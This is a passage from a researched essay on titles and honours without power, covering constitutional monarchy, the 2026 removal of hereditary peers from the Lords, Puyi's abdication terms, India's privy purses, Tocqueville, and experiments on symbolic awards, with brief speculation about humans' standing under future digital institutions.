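Bogdanor also thinks that people bear the disorientation of reform more easily when the head of state stays the same. This may be why Gladstone, Attlee and most other prime ministers of the British left were staunch royalists. In 1949 George VI took the title of Head of the Commonwealth so that India could remain a member as a republic, and Bogdanor thinks such symbolism helped Britain adjust to losing its empire.

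Some statistical evidence supports this. *Economic Growth and Institutional Reform in Modern Monarchies and Republics* (Bjørnskov and Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) followed 27 countries from 1820 to 2000 and found no significant difference in growth between monarchies and republics overall. After large reforms, however, republics went through a slump, while monarchies benefited within ten years. The paper offers only tentative explanations, and a crown that reassures people is one of several things that might account for the pattern.

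Governments gain legitimacy from a monarch too. Because nobody competes for the position, no party has lost it, and people who voted against the government can still respect the head of state. In a 1956 poll reported by Bogdanor, 35 per cent of people in Britain even believed that God had chosen the queen. Morris and Hazell, in *European Monarchies*, mention that a busy prime minister can also send a royal to ceremonies and trade missions. They add that governments support the monarchy on the condition that it stays out of politics.

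### Barber's exemplar

Ginsburg and colleagues want to explain why monarchies survive, while Barber asks what would justify keeping one. He is not convinced by the argument that a monarch provides insurance against crises. Recognising and resolving a crisis both take skill, and heredity is a very poor way to select for it. Good advisers don't remove the problem, because the monarch still has to choose them and judge their advice. Barber also notes that writers often describe the monarch as politically inert and then, a few pages later, praise the monarch's useful contribution to government.

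Barber finds a better justification in social psychology. Groups often have a prototypical member, a real or imagined figure who embodies what it means to belong. He thinks a monarch can be this figure for a state. Many people find it easier to feel attached to a person than to a constitution, and the royal family lets them imagine the nation as a larger family. A monarch who fills this role benefits the state even if she never resolves a crisis.

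People who disagree about politics can share the same exemplar because each sees something different in her. Barber imagines a monarch giving a speech about protecting nature. An environmentalist hears a call to act on climate change, a farmer hears approval of how farmers manage the land, and a hiker hears support for footpaths. A politician would eventually have to vote on a bill and disappoint one of them. On this account, the monarch's lack of power helps her do her job because she never has to make that choice.

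The role is still difficult. The monarch must say enough to seem like a person, but not so much that she divides people, and over a long reign a safe opinion can become controversial. Barber expects heredity to produce someone who cannot do this sooner or later. Voters can replace a bad president and keep the presidency, which has value as a product of democracy even when its holder is failing, but a monarchy has no such value. Barber doubts that people will go back to ignoring the idea that birth entitles someone to rank once they have looked at it closely. He considers that idea a moral drawback even while the monarchy is popular.

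He therefore calls monarchy "time-limited", though he would leave a successful monarch in place. He does not say how long monarchy will last, so the prediction is hard to test. Spain is slight evidence against it, because the monarchy survived even though Juan Carlos's affairs and tax avoidance later badly damaged his reputation.

### Whether monarchy makes democracy stable

If monarchs do reassure people and resolve crises, monarchies should be unusually stable, and at first sight they are. Only about one country in five is a constitutional monarchy, but Morris and Hazell counted nine monarchies among the top fifteen countries in the 2018 democracy ranking by the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research firm. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes the countries in its highest category as extremely stable. It ranks the five Nordic countries and New Zealand at the top. Four of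 these six are monarchies, but Finland and Iceland are republics and do just as well.

Bogdanor, who supports the monarchy, warns against concluding that the crown made these countries stable. He thinks it more likely that countries which moved steadily towards democracy never had a reason to remove their monarchs. Less fortunate countries lost their monarchs to wars and revolutions, and so appear in the comparison as troubled republics.

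It is also hard to tell whether monarchy makes countries prosperous or prosperity preserves monarchies. *Symbolic Unity, Dynastic Continuity, and Countervailing Power* (2018) used data on 137 countries from 1900 to 2010 and found that monarchies protect property rights better than republics and have higher living standards as a result. In *Constitutional monarchy and long-run economic growth*, Garoupa and Spruk (2025) compared 37 countries between 1870 and 2018, using the different dates of regime changes to separate cause from effect. They concluded that prosperity had preserved the monarchies. Poorer constitutional monarchies failed to produce lasting growth, and the republics that replaced them did better.

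Their result supports Bogdanor, but wealth cannot be the whole explanation. Geloso points out that Japan kept its throne, though before the Second World War it was only about as rich as Italy. Spain does not fit either, because it restored its monarchy after a civil war and a long dictatorship, before it had a stable democracy. Spruk himself calls Spain a remarkable exception in Cato Unbound's *Monarchy* (2021). But Portugal also went from dictatorship to stable democracy in the 1970s, as a republic.

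Having a monarch does not prevent democratic decline either. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, named the United Kingdom among the countries newly moving towards autocracy, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies* (2026). One country is weak evidence, and Italy, a republic, is on the same list. On balance, Bogdanor's explanation accounts for most of the correlation. The argument that a monarch protects a state in a crisis rests on a few episodes, such as Spain in 1981, and we cannot know how those would have ended without a monarch.

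A monarchy can also survive without doing much for anyone. Leopold III of Belgium surrendered to Germany in 1940 against his ministers' advice and spent the years after the war in exile. In a 1950 referendum, 58% of voters supported his return, but the country split by region. A general strike followed his return, and he gave up the throne to his son Baudouin. Ginsburg and colleagues describe the Belgian monarchy since then as powerless and relatively unpopular. They suggest it survives through inertia and because Belgians cannot agree on a replacement.

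## The hereditary House of Lords, from veto to title

A hereditary peer holds a title, such as duke, earl or baron, that passes down a family, usually from father to son. In 1910 most of these titles came with a seat in the House of Lords, and the Lords could reject any bill. Since 29 April 2026 no hereditary title has carried a seat. Parliament made this change over 115 years through several Acts, none of which abolished the titles.

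| Act | What hereditary peers lost | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament Act 1911 | The veto over most bills | A delay of about two years, or one month for bills on tax and spending |
| Parliament Act 1949 | One of the two years | A delay of about a year |
| Life Peerages Act 1958 | Their near-monopoly of seats | Every seat they already had, and their heirs' right to it |
| Peerage Act 1963 | Nothing (they gained the right to give up a title) | Their seats, if they kept the title |
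| House of Lords Act 1999 | The automatic right to a seat, so that 667 peers left | 92 places, and all the titles |
| House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 | The last places | The titles |

### A veto becomes a delay

In 1909 the Lords blocked the Liberal government's "People's Budget". The Institute for Government, a think tank, traces the Parliament Act 1911 to that quarrel. The peers passed it only after learning that George V was ready to create enough new peers to outvote them.

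The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) sets out the rules for passing bills without the Lords' consent. A bill that deals only with tax and spending can become law this way a month after reaching the Lords. For most other bills, the Commons at first had to pass the same text in three successive sessions of Parliament, and the 1949 Act cut this to two. In practice, the Lords can now delay such a bill for at least 13 months. They kept a full veto over any bill to prolong a Parliament beyond five years, so a Commons majority cannot postpone an election on its own.

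The Lords twice rejected the shorter delay in 1948, according to UK Parliament. The Commons then used the 1911 procedure to enact it without their consent. Because the peers had lost their veto, they could not protect the power of delay that had replaced it.

A power of delay is weaker than a veto but stronger than a ceremonial role. A minister who ignores the king's warning faces only an awkward audience, whereas ignoring the Lords may mean waiting 13 months. Suppose a government values a bill at 100, and the wait would reduce that to 85. It does better to accept any Lords amendment that leaves the bill worth more than 85. Towards the end of a Parliament, the government may not have 13 months left, and then the delay works as a veto.

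The Commons has overridden the Lords in this way only seven times since 1911, not counting bills on tax and spending. The Hansard Society says that the Lords often back down because they know they can be overridden, and that nobody can measure how often. The number may also be low because ministers often give way first. By convention, according to UK Parliament, peers do not vote down a government bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto.

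Much of the Lords' influence comes from correcting details. Horne (2026), in *The Challenge of Lords Reform*, draws on his time as a lawyer for committees in both Houses. He thinks the Lords scrutinise bills better than the Commons, where constituency work and party pressure take up members' time.

### The assisted dying bill

In June 2025 the Commons passed a backbencher's bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales seek help to end their lives. The majority was 23, and the government was neutral. In the Lords, members tabled over 1,200 amendments, according to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?*, and spent 14 days on them in committee. They had agreed to only three when the session ended in spring 2026 and the bill fell.

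The Lords never voted the assisted dying bill down. Its supporters brought it back in the next session, hoping to use the 1911 procedure if the Lords blocked it again. *The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2026) explains that a second refusal would normally have led straight to royal assent. But the procedure requires the same text, so MPs could only suggest changes to the Lords, not make them.

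On 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected the assisted dying bill by 286 votes to 270. Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026) reports that one MP who changed sides told the House she had never been entirely comfortable with her earlier vote.

The delay stopped the bill, which would have become law if the Lords had passed it in the first session. A purely ceremonial body could not have imposed that delay. But the delay worked by giving the Commons time to change its mind, which a large, settled majority probably would not have done. This bill was also unusually easy to stop, because it was not a manifesto promise and the government did not whip MPs to support it. The Associated Press says unelected lawmakers "effectively filibustered" the bill, while opponents said it lacked safeguards for vulnerable people.

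This power belonged to the House as a whole, and by then hereditary peers held only about a tenth of the seats.

### How hereditary peers lost their seats

The Life Peerages Act 1958 let governments appoint peers whose titles would end when they died. The hereditary share of the House shrank as life peers arrived, although the Act removed no hereditary peers.

Lord Moore, a life peer, thinks the Lords' loss of power was good for everyone. In a debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2026), he argued that the Lords had been better since 1911 and 1958 than when they were really powerful. He offered "a little theory" that members who doubt their right to be there are on their best behaviour.

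By the 1960s a title could be a burden to an ambitious politician because it barred the holder from the Commons, where power lay. Tony Benn, a Labour MP, lost his seat there when he inherited his father's title, Viscount Stansgate, in 1960. He campaigned for the right to give it up, which the Peerage Act 1963 granted. Benn returned to the Commons, and the Earl of Home gave up his earldom the same year to sit there as prime minister.

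In 1999 Tony Blair's Labour government set out to remove all hereditary peers from the House of Lords. During one debate the Earl of Burford, a duke's heir, climbed onto the Lord Chancellor's seat and denounced the bill as treason. The Conservative leader in the Lords had already agreed privately with the government that his side would let the bill through and 92 hereditary peers would stay until a further reform. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Irvine, called the compromise "binding in honour" on those who agreed to it.

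Two of the 92 were the Earl Marshal and the Lord Great Chamberlain, who have ceremonial duties on state occasions. Fellow peers elected the other 90, and from 2002 vacancies were filled through by-elections. One by-election in 2016 had seven candidates and three voters. The winner, Viscount Thurso, had sat in the Commons for 14 years after losing his place in the Lords. Lord Grocott, a Labour peer, tried five times to end the by-elections with a two-clause bill, but the bill never got past the committee stage.

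### The Act of 2026

Sir Keir Starmer's government introduced a bill to remove the remaining hereditary peers in September 2024. The Lords amended it, by a majority of 37, to let the sitting hereditary peers stay. Lord Newby, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that 41 Conservative hereditary peers had voted, so they had decided it in their own favour. In the Commons, 77 MPs backed the amendment, and it was rejected by a majority of 259. On 10 March 2026 the Lords gave way without a vote.

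The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* repeals the exception made in 1999. It also lifts the bar on the remaining hereditary peers sitting in the Commons and ends the Lords' role in judging claims to hereditary titles, but it does not abolish the titles.

On 10 March there were 85 hereditary members, all of them men, and the oldest was 95. The House of Lords Library records that 29 of them received life peerages, three announced in December 2025 and 26 in May 2026. The 26 included Tony Benn's son, who had inherited the title his father gave up. By the Library's list, 11 of the 16 members with less than five years' service received life peerages, compared with 3 of the 20 who had served for more than forty. Age explains some of this difference, but the parties also chose whom to nominate, and the leader of the Lords, Baroness Smith of Basildon, said that the opposition relied on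 hereditary peers' experience on its front bench and in committees.

A life peerage comes with a new title, but the House still uses the older, more senior one. Earl Howe is now also Lord Curzon of Amersham, but other members still call him Earl Howe. He inherited that rank, but he now sits in the House by appointment. Parallel Parliament (2026) reports that the peers who left have the same access to the building as retired members.

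The Earl Marshal and the Lord Great Chamberlain lost their seats too, but they keep their ceremonial offices. One peer, quoted by Westminster Brief, called it "very mean-spirited" to include them in the removal.

### What the departing peers said

The Earl of Devon, who was not among the 29, spoke in March 2026 as a "departing hereditary" and compared himself to a dismissed employee. He said that some families had served for almost 900 years and were getting seven weeks' notice, less than the statutory minimum. He feared that the hereditary monarchy might be next. He would love to come back, "but only on merit", and thought that hereditary peers should not use their privilege to secure life peerages.

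Lord Strathclyde, who was on the list for a life peerage two months later, called the bill to remove the hereditary peers a "nasty little Bill". He said voters had given the government a mandate to end the hereditary right to sit, but not to expel people who had served for years. The hereditary peers were there by accident of birth, he said, but they had chosen to serve and had received little thanks. In 1999 he had called the earlier bill a scar on the face of history, and he now said the scar had not healed.

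Lord True, who led the Conservatives in the Lords, objected that a prime minister should not choose his opponents in Parliament. He still advised his side to accept the bill and asked members to respect each other's feelings. He also recalled that peers had secured the 1807 act abolishing the slave trade and moved the first Reform Act in 1832.

Baroness Smith answered that the bill's principle was that nobody should sit in Parliament because of an inherited title, and that it had never been about what individuals contributed. Parliament had agreed on this in 1999, so the peers had had about 25 years' notice. Lord Moore thought that continuity brought a certain wisdom, and she replied that "wisdom is not hereditary". She also thanked those who were leaving.

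Her colleague Nick Thomas-Symonds, a minister in the Commons, was less gentle in the government's press release, *Hereditary Peers Bill passes in House of Lords*. He said Parliament should never be "a gallery of old boys' networks".

The speeches are an unrepresentative sample, because the people who made them cared about the House, whereas many of the 667 who left in 1999 had seldom attended. The departing peers who spoke complained about losing their work, their colleagues and their part in public life, and none of them described keeping their rank as a consolation. Devon still thought the titles mattered, however, and asked the House to let daughters inherit them.

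### Whether a title is a resting place

This history might suggest that honour without power is a stable position for a declining group, or that the group will lose its honour next.

The record of "temporary" arrangements seems to support the gloomier view. Parliament stated in the 1911 Act that it intended to create a chamber on a "popular instead of hereditary basis", according to Mark Pack's *The concessions behind the 1911 Parliament Act*. In 1999, hereditary peers still held more than half the seats. The 92 places kept that year as an interim measure lasted until 2026. Both arrangements lasted decades longer than their critics wanted, though the hereditary peers lost seats when each one ended.

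The 92 hereditary peers had power as well as honour. They could speak, amend bills and vote, and in the case Newby described their votes carried an amendment. The government argued that nobody should inherit a vote on laws, and that argument does not apply to hereditary peers who no longer have a vote.

The 667 peers who left in 1999 are a better test, because they kept only their titles. Their families have held those titles for the 26 years since, and a government with a large majority left the titles alone even while it was removing the last hereditary seats. This suggests that a leftover honour is easier to keep than a leftover share of power, although 26 years is a short test.

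The life peerages fit the bargaining game of Ginsburg and colleagues, in which a side certain to lose can still keep something if a fight would hurt the winner. The peers could not stop the bill, but they could use up the government's time. The Lords spent 41 hours on it in committee and at the next stage. In a Commons debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill*, a supporter of the bill accused the Conservatives of holding up legislation on football, employment and renting to protect the hereditary peers. The government then offered the life peerages, and the opposition dropped its resistance.

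Those seats may not last either. Lord True warned the life peers that they would have nobody else to blame once the hereditary peers were gone. A Lords committee has proposed a retirement age of 80, phased in over five years from July 2029, according to the House of Lords Library. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, wants to replace the House with a senate. *Andy Burnham says he won't hold back on early changes* (Mahmood, 2026) reported this before he took office. Green, in *A Burnham premiership looks promising for constitutional reform*, thinks fundamental change unlikely before the next election.

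The peers who left with only a title have no votes or parliamentary time to bargain with. Their titles are safe mainly because nobody would gain much by abolishing them. That could change. Thomas-Symonds called hereditary peerages themselves "archaic and undemocratic", and revolutionary France abolished its nobles' titles as well as their privileges.

The titles could also disappear without anyone abolishing them. British governments have created only three hereditary peerages outside the royal family since January 1965, all in 1983 and 1984, and two of those have already died out because the holder had no son. Most of the older titles can also pass only to men, so they die out when the male line ends.

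## Honours promised in treaties and constitutions, and later withdrawn

Unlike the British peers, the last emperor of China and the princes of India received written promises of lasting honour when they gave up power. The Chinese settlement lasted less than thirteen years, and the Indian constitutional guarantee about twenty-two.

### Puyi's settlement

By early 1912 republican revolutionaries held much of southern China, but the Qing dynasty still held Beijing. To avoid a long war, the republicans offered the court generous terms. On 12 February the court announced the abdication of the emperor Puyi, who had just turned six. In the abdication edict, which the Internet Modern History Sourcebook reprints, the imperial family looked forward to "the respectful treatment of the nation".

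Exploring Chinese History's *The Articles of Favorable Treatment* gives the terms in full. Puyi kept his title, and the republic owed him the courtesies due to a foreign monarch. He would receive 4 million taels of silver a year, later changed to 4 million dollars in the new currency. He could stay in the Forbidden City, in the middle of Beijing, until he moved to the Summer Palace outside the city. The republic also promised to protect his private property and to maintain his ancestors' tombs "in perpetuity". It would keep the imperial guard at full strength but under the control of its own war ministry, so Puyi had no force of his own to hold the republic to the other articles.

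The republic treated Puyi with courtesy. According to Edward Rhoads's history *Manchus and Han*, when Puyi married in 1922 the government sent a Manchu general, Yinchang, who bowed to him as he would to a foreign sovereign. Yinchang then said the bow was on behalf of the republic and that he would now greet His Majesty privately, and he knelt and touched his head to the floor.

The republic was much worse at paying the court's annual grant. In November 1915 the finance ministry handed over $700,000, less than a fifth of that year's grant. For the emperor's wedding, officials apologised for the arrears and sent $100,000, with $20,000 as a present and $80,000 towards what they already owed. The court was extravagant as well as underpaid, and it sold and pawned palace treasures to cover its expenses. Critics then accused it of selling the nation's property, so the arrears helped to make the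 emperor unpopular.

President Yuan Shikai had a clause put into the 1914 constitution that made the settlement "effective forever without change". That December he imposed extra restrictions on the court. After his death in 1916, Parliament drafted a new constitution without the clause, and the court's friends lobbied unsuccessfully to restore it.

In July 1917 a royalist general, Zhang Xun, put Puyi back on the throne for twelve days. Four of the men who had negotiated the settlement, including the court's own representative, declared that it was now void. But Duan Qirui, the general who defeated Zhang, treated the eleven-year-old emperor as Zhang's victim and left the terms in force. Another general, Feng Yuxiang, wanted the terms abolished. He and his allies warned that countless others would follow Zhang's example as long as there was a court to rally around.

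Feng took Beijing in October 1924. On 5 November his soldiers entered the palace with an ultimatum addressed to "Mr. Puyi", which gave him three hours to leave. Feng's revised terms ended the imperial title and cut the grant to $500,000 a year, and the government apparently never paid even that. Puyi took refuge with the Japanese, who later made him the figurehead of the state they set up in Manchuria.

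Many people welcomed the expulsion. Sun Yat-sen, the leader of the revolution, said the court had no grounds for complaint because it had broken the terms itself. It had never moved to the Summer Palace, it still handed out imperial honours, and it had gone along with Zhang Xun. His point is fair, but it does not explain the timing. The worst breach was seven years old by then and had been forgiven by the government of the day, but control of Beijing had since changed hands.

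The scholar Hu Shi called the expulsion the republic's "most unsavoury act", and Duan thought that breaking what amounted to a treaty would make foreign governments distrust China. Zhang Zuolin, the general who controlled Beijing from 1926, had reportedly disapproved too, but when loyalists petitioned for the old terms that July, his interior ministry refused. Zhang might well have left the emperor in the palace if he had found him there, but he would do nothing to put him back. In 1928 Nationalist soldiers used dynamite to rob two of the tombs that the republic had promised to guard for ever.

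### The Indian privy purses

When Britain left India in 1947, hundreds of princes ruled almost half of its territory. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister responsible for their states, used inducements and threats to bring them into the new union. Vollmer (1975), in *Die Streichung der Fürstenabfindungen*, counts 278 minor rulers who became landowners and lost their land in later reforms. Another 284 received a privy purse, a tax-free yearly payment based on the revenue they had once controlled. The Maharaja of Mysore got 2.6 million rupees and the Raja of Dharkoti 2,400. Together the purses cost 58 million rupees a year.

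The princes also kept their titles, their ceremonial functions and various exemptions from taxes and charges. According to The Wire's *From the Royal Takht to the Ballot Box*, they were also allowed car number plates with the names and coats of arms of states that no longer existed.

Two articles of the 1950 constitution protected all this. Article 291 charged the purses to the central government's main fund, so Parliament did not vote on them each year. Article 362 required legislatures and governments to pay "due regard" to the promises about the princes' rights and dignities.

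Patel told the assembly drafting the constitution that the princes' purses were a small price for a bloodless revolution, and that failing to pay them would be a breach of faith. Pandian (1993) quotes the speech in *Shri Raghunathrao Ganpatrao vs Union Of India*, along with a calculation by Patel's senior official, V. P. Menon. Menon pointed out that the princes had given up cash balances of about 770 million rupees, which alone would have paid for the purses for thirteen years.

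For almost twenty years the finance ministry paid the purses every quarter and hardly anyone objected. In May 1967 the left wing of the ruling Congress Party got an attack on them added to the party's programme. Geographic Insights suggests the attack was motivated by several princes joining the opposition Swatantra Party, which had just beaten a number of Congress candidates. Vollmer gives more weight to the fact that the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, faced a challenge inside her own party and had reason to move left.

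In September 1970 her government put a constitutional amendment to Parliament. It passed the lower house, but the upper house voted 149 to 75 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. The Hindu reported that one member, who had been ill all morning, reached the chamber a few seconds after the doors closed. His vote would have made the result 150 out of 225, exactly two-thirds.

The cabinet met within hours and advised the president, V. V. Giri, to withdraw recognition from every prince at once. Only recognised rulers could draw a purse, so this would have had the same effect as the failed amendment. Giri signed the order that day, relying on a clause of the constitution that the amendment would have deleted.

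Five princes went to the Supreme Court. The government argued that a purse was a political pension, which it could stop when its policy changed. In December the judges found for the princes by nine to two, and the payments resumed. Justice Shah (1970), in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*, reasoned that the president's power to recognise rulers existed to make the constitution's arrangements work, so the president could use it to settle who the ruler of a state was, but not to get rid of rulers altogether.

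Gandhi then called an early election. Her party did not mention the purses during the campaign because in many places it depended on the local prince's support. It won by a landslide. In December 1971, with war against Pakistan imminent or under way, the lower house passed a new amendment by 381 votes to 6 and the upper house by 167 to 7. The amendment, *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971*, ended both the purses and the recognition of rulers. Gandhi had spoken of compensation in 1970, but nobody negotiated over it now. Most of the princes' association had earlier refused to discuss any compromise, and by August 1971, when its members were considering giving up part of their purses voluntarily, it was too late.

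The Supreme Court had earlier stopped a president from ignoring the constitution's promise, but in 1993 it upheld the amendment in which Parliament deleted that promise.

### Tocqueville on privilege without function

The Indian government said it abolished the princes' privileges because they were "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes". The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville had described the same complaint a century earlier. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he asked why French peasants hated their nobles' privileges so much in 1789, when peasants in much of Germany were still serfs and seemed to resent their lords less.

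Tocqueville begins with the medieval lord, who took a great deal from the peasants but also kept order, judged disputes and defended them, so they could see their dues as payment for his work. Royal officials gradually took over this work. By the eighteenth century, he thought, the lord was just another inhabitant of the parish, set apart by his exemptions. He still escaped the main direct tax, hunted over other people's crops and collected a fee when land was sold. Peasants could find these rights intolerable even if they grew no heavier, because the lord no longer did the work that had justified them.

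Tocqueville added that many French peasants had come to own land, so they felt every due they owed a lord as a loss from their own harvest. A serf with nothing of his own might not much care which lord took a share. Tocqueville contrasted France with England, where aristocrats paid taxes and still ran local government.

Historians have accepted parts of Tocqueville's argument. John Markoff, in *The Abolition of Feudalism* (1996), analysed the lists of grievances that parishes drew up in 1789. Country people complained about royal taxes even more than about their lords, but they tended to ask for taxes to be reformed and for lords' dues to be abolished. Markoff thinks they were judging each payment by whether they got any service for it, which is close to Tocqueville's view and rests on much better evidence than he had.

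The picture of an idle nobility has held up less well. Guy Chaussinand-Nogaret argued in the 1970s that many nobles were energetic investors and reformers. Nobles also filled most of the high posts in the army, the law courts and the royal administration, including the posts of the officials who had displaced the village lord. So Tocqueville's account describes the village better than the state as a whole.

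French revolutionaries abolished noble privileges in 1789 and titles in 1790. When the monarchy returned in 1814, its new constitution gave the old nobles their titles back, but without any exemption from taxes or public duties. Britain's peers have been in a similar position since the Act of 2026, with titles that place almost no burden on other people.

### Why the promises stopped working

| | What the holders had | Who could enforce it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
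|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Title, palace, 4 million a year and care of the tombs | Nobody outside the government of the day | February 1912 to November 1924 | A general's ultimatum |
| India | Purses, titles and privileges | The Supreme Court, until Parliament changed the constitution | January 1950 to December 1971 | A constitutional amendment |
| France | Tax exemptions, dues and honours, from law and custom rather than a treaty | The royal courts | Several centuries | The revolutionary assembly, 1789–90 |

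In China and India the terms reflected how strong each side was when it signed. The Qing court could have prolonged a civil war, and the princes could have refused to merge their states. Once they had handed over their armies and revenues, neither could make that threat again. K. S. Malle Gowda, a member from Mysore who voted against abolition, made this point about the princes in the upper house (Rajya Sabha, *The Constitution (Twenty-Fourth Amendment) Bill, 1970*, 1970). He said they now had far more reason to accept the prime minister's terms than they had had to accept Patel's, when they could still refuse. He therefore wanted her to negotiate, because she would get most of what she wanted without breaking a promise.

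Rasheeduddin Khan, who supported the bill, appealed to a doctrine of international law under which a treaty can lapse when circumstances change fundamentally. But the main change in circumstances was that the princes had kept their side of the agreement, which weakens his argument.

In the bargaining game of Ginsburg and colleagues, a side with no chance of winning can keep at most *c*, the amount the winner loses by fighting. The game has no term for promises, but one is easy to add. If the winner loses a further *b* by breaking a promise, through lawsuits, lost votes or lost trust, the weaker side can keep up to *c* + *b*. With *c* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.15, it can keep up to a quarter of the surplus. If *b* falls to zero, it could lose everything above 0.1.

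In India, *b* was high in 1970, when the government lacked the votes to change the constitution and lost in court. After the election it was close to zero, although the wording of the promise had not changed. In China, *b* was never much more than the embarrassment of breaking one's word, which mattered to Duan but not to Feng. Humans who gave up power in return for constitutional honours would have the same problem if digital institutions could amend the constitution.

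The purses cost little, at least in India. They came to about a tenth of a rupee a year for each of the 540 million people Malle Gowda spoke of. But in a poor country, a payment to a maharaja is conspicuous and easy to resent. Gandhi could attack it at little political risk, and told Parliament in 1971 that by taking away some of the princes' pomp "we are giving them the opportunity to be men".

Changes in leadership also mattered. Patel died in 1950, and the faction of Congress that had broken with Indira Gandhi voted against abolition in 1970. Feng had never accepted the Chinese settlement, and neither had the Nationalists who took Beijing in 1928. But even the people who made a promise did not always keep it, as the Chinese negotiators showed in 1917. Remaining useful may protect the holder better, as it did Japan's emperors under the Tokugawa shoguns.

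### What the holders kept

Losing the legal status did not ruin everyone who had it. Mysore's agreement with the government had confirmed the maharaja's ownership of his private property, and the 1971 amendment did not take that away. The government also eased the change with transitional provisions, which a minister introducing Rajya Sabha's *The Rulers of Indian States (Abolition of Privileges) Bill, 1972* (1972) said would let the former rulers adjust gradually. French nobles as a group were still among the country's largest landowners after the Revolution.

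Several Indian princely families used their local standing, which the law could not abolish, to win votes. Vijaya Raje Scindia, of the former ruling house of Gwalior, and her son Madhavrao both won seats in the 1971 election. Amarinder Singh, whose father was the last ruling Maharaja of Patiala, later became chief minister of Punjab. These families had lost a guaranteed rank that carried no power, and they gained power through elections. The Nawab of Pataudi, who had captained India at cricket, also stood in the 1971 election but got only about 5 per cent of the vote. People tend to remember the successes, and much less is known about the heirs of rulers like the Raja of Dharkoti.

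Puyi did far worse than the Indian princes, perhaps because his standing depended on a single court in a single palace. The government kept the palace and most of its art, and opened the palace as a museum within a year. The princes had hundreds of separate followings, and many of their former subjects kept using the titles though no law required it. In 2025 the Rajasthan High Court was still ordering people to leave "maharaja" and "princess" out of court papers.

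## Honorary posts, and how people fare with respect but no control

Most titles without authority are more modest than a maharaja's, and some honors, such as medals, come with no post. A retired professor may become a professor emeritus, who usually keeps her title, her library card and perhaps a desk, but loses her vote on hiring. A charity may make its former chair an honorary president, who speaks at the annual dinner but no longer runs the charity.

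Economists have tested why people work for years to win some of these honours but care little about others. Psychologists have tried to measure how much respect and power each add to a person's happiness.

### What makes an honour worth having

Gallus, Campbell and Gneezy (2025) explain in *Awards* that an award can be valuable in three ways. It may bring something tangible, such as money or a lighter teaching load. It may show other people something about the winner. It may also settle the winner's doubts, for example by confirming a soldier's belief that he is brave. The money is often secondary. The Royal Agricultural Society of England gave both medals and cash, and the medals seem to have mattered more.

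An award is most informative when onlookers could not have judged for themselves. According to one explanation, which Gallus and colleagues repeat, Napoleon created the Légion d'honneur because brave soldiers needed a medal as evidence of their courage. Everyone can see who is brave in a small raid, but hardly anyone can in a mass army.

Suppose an army has 1,000 soldiers, of whom 200 are unusually brave. A general who watches closely gives out 200 medals, and 160 of them go to brave soldiers. A stranger who meets a man with a medal can be 80% sure that he is brave. If the general instead picks the 200 names at random, about 40 medals go to brave soldiers. The stranger can then be only 20% sure, which is no better than if there were no medals, and the same is true if all 1,000 soldiers get one.

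For a medal to be worth having, it must be scarce, the giver must be able to tell who deserves it, and the soldiers must have done something for the giver to judge. A rank that digital institutions gave to every human would carry no information about any particular human, though it could still set humans apart from other minds.

### Experiments with awards

In *Getting More Work for Nothing?*, Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011) hired students to work on a database for an international charity and offered some of them a congratulatory card, with no material value, for the best performance. Those offered the card did about 12% more work on average than the others.

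Economists later hired more than 300 people for three hours of data entry. After two hours, they gave some groups surprise thank-you cards signed by the head of the research institute. Output rose most when only the best workers got a card, which supports the point about scarcity. Most of the increase came from workers who did not get a card.

Neckermann, Cueni and Frey (2012) found in *Awards at Work* that employees who won an award also improved at a part of the job that the award did not cover. The improvement was much larger after a first award than after later ones.

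*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) describes an experiment that tested whether an award would persuade new volunteer editors of the German-language Wikipedia to stay. The giver's reputation was central, and well-regarded senior editors lent their names to the award. Each month about 370 newcomers passed a screening for problem users such as vandals and advertisers, and Gallus chose 150 of them at random to receive the award. The experiment covered 4,007 people over eleven months. The share who were still active a month later was 20% higher among the winners than among the rest, and some of the difference lasted for a year. Most of these editors used pseudonyms, so the award could not help their careers.

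The winners read that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers that month, but not that they had been chosen by lottery over about 220 others who deserved the award just as much. All the winners had done something useful, so the praise was not false, but they probably thought that experienced editors had singled them out. The experiment cannot show whether the award would have worked if they had known how Gallus chose them.

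Awards can also backfire. Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2021), in *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, ran an experiment with 15,329 students in American schools. They promised some students a symbolic award for perfect attendance and gave others a surprise award for past perfect attendance. The promise did not improve attendance on average, and attendance fell once the offer ended. The surprise award lowered attendance.

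Robinson and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Their follow-up surveys suggest that students took the award as a sign that perfect attendance was unusual and that the school did not expect it. A student who had already done more than the school expected could feel free to take a day off. An honour therefore reveals something about the giver's expectations. An honour for something easy can show that the giver expected very little, and it can also be patronising.

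There is some evidence that recognition raises effort most when the work feels pointless. Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) varied how meaningful a job seemed to the people doing it. Money raised effort whether or not the job seemed meaningful, but recognition had less effect when it seemed meaningful. The researchers suggest that meaning and recognition may motivate people in the same way. If so, honours might partly make up for a lack of purpose.

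However, all of these experiments measured effort by people who had something to do. The organisations also got, or hoped to get, something in return for their cards and certificates. Digital institutions with no use for human work would not have that reason to honour anyone.

### Titles with nothing to do

In French, *mise au placard* ("putting in the cupboard") is when an employer who cannot or will not dismiss an employee takes away their work but leaves their title and salary. The employee still comes in every morning, but nobody needs anything from them. The psychologist Dominique Lhuilier studied people in this position for her book *Placardisés* (2002), whose subtitle describes them as excluded inside the company.

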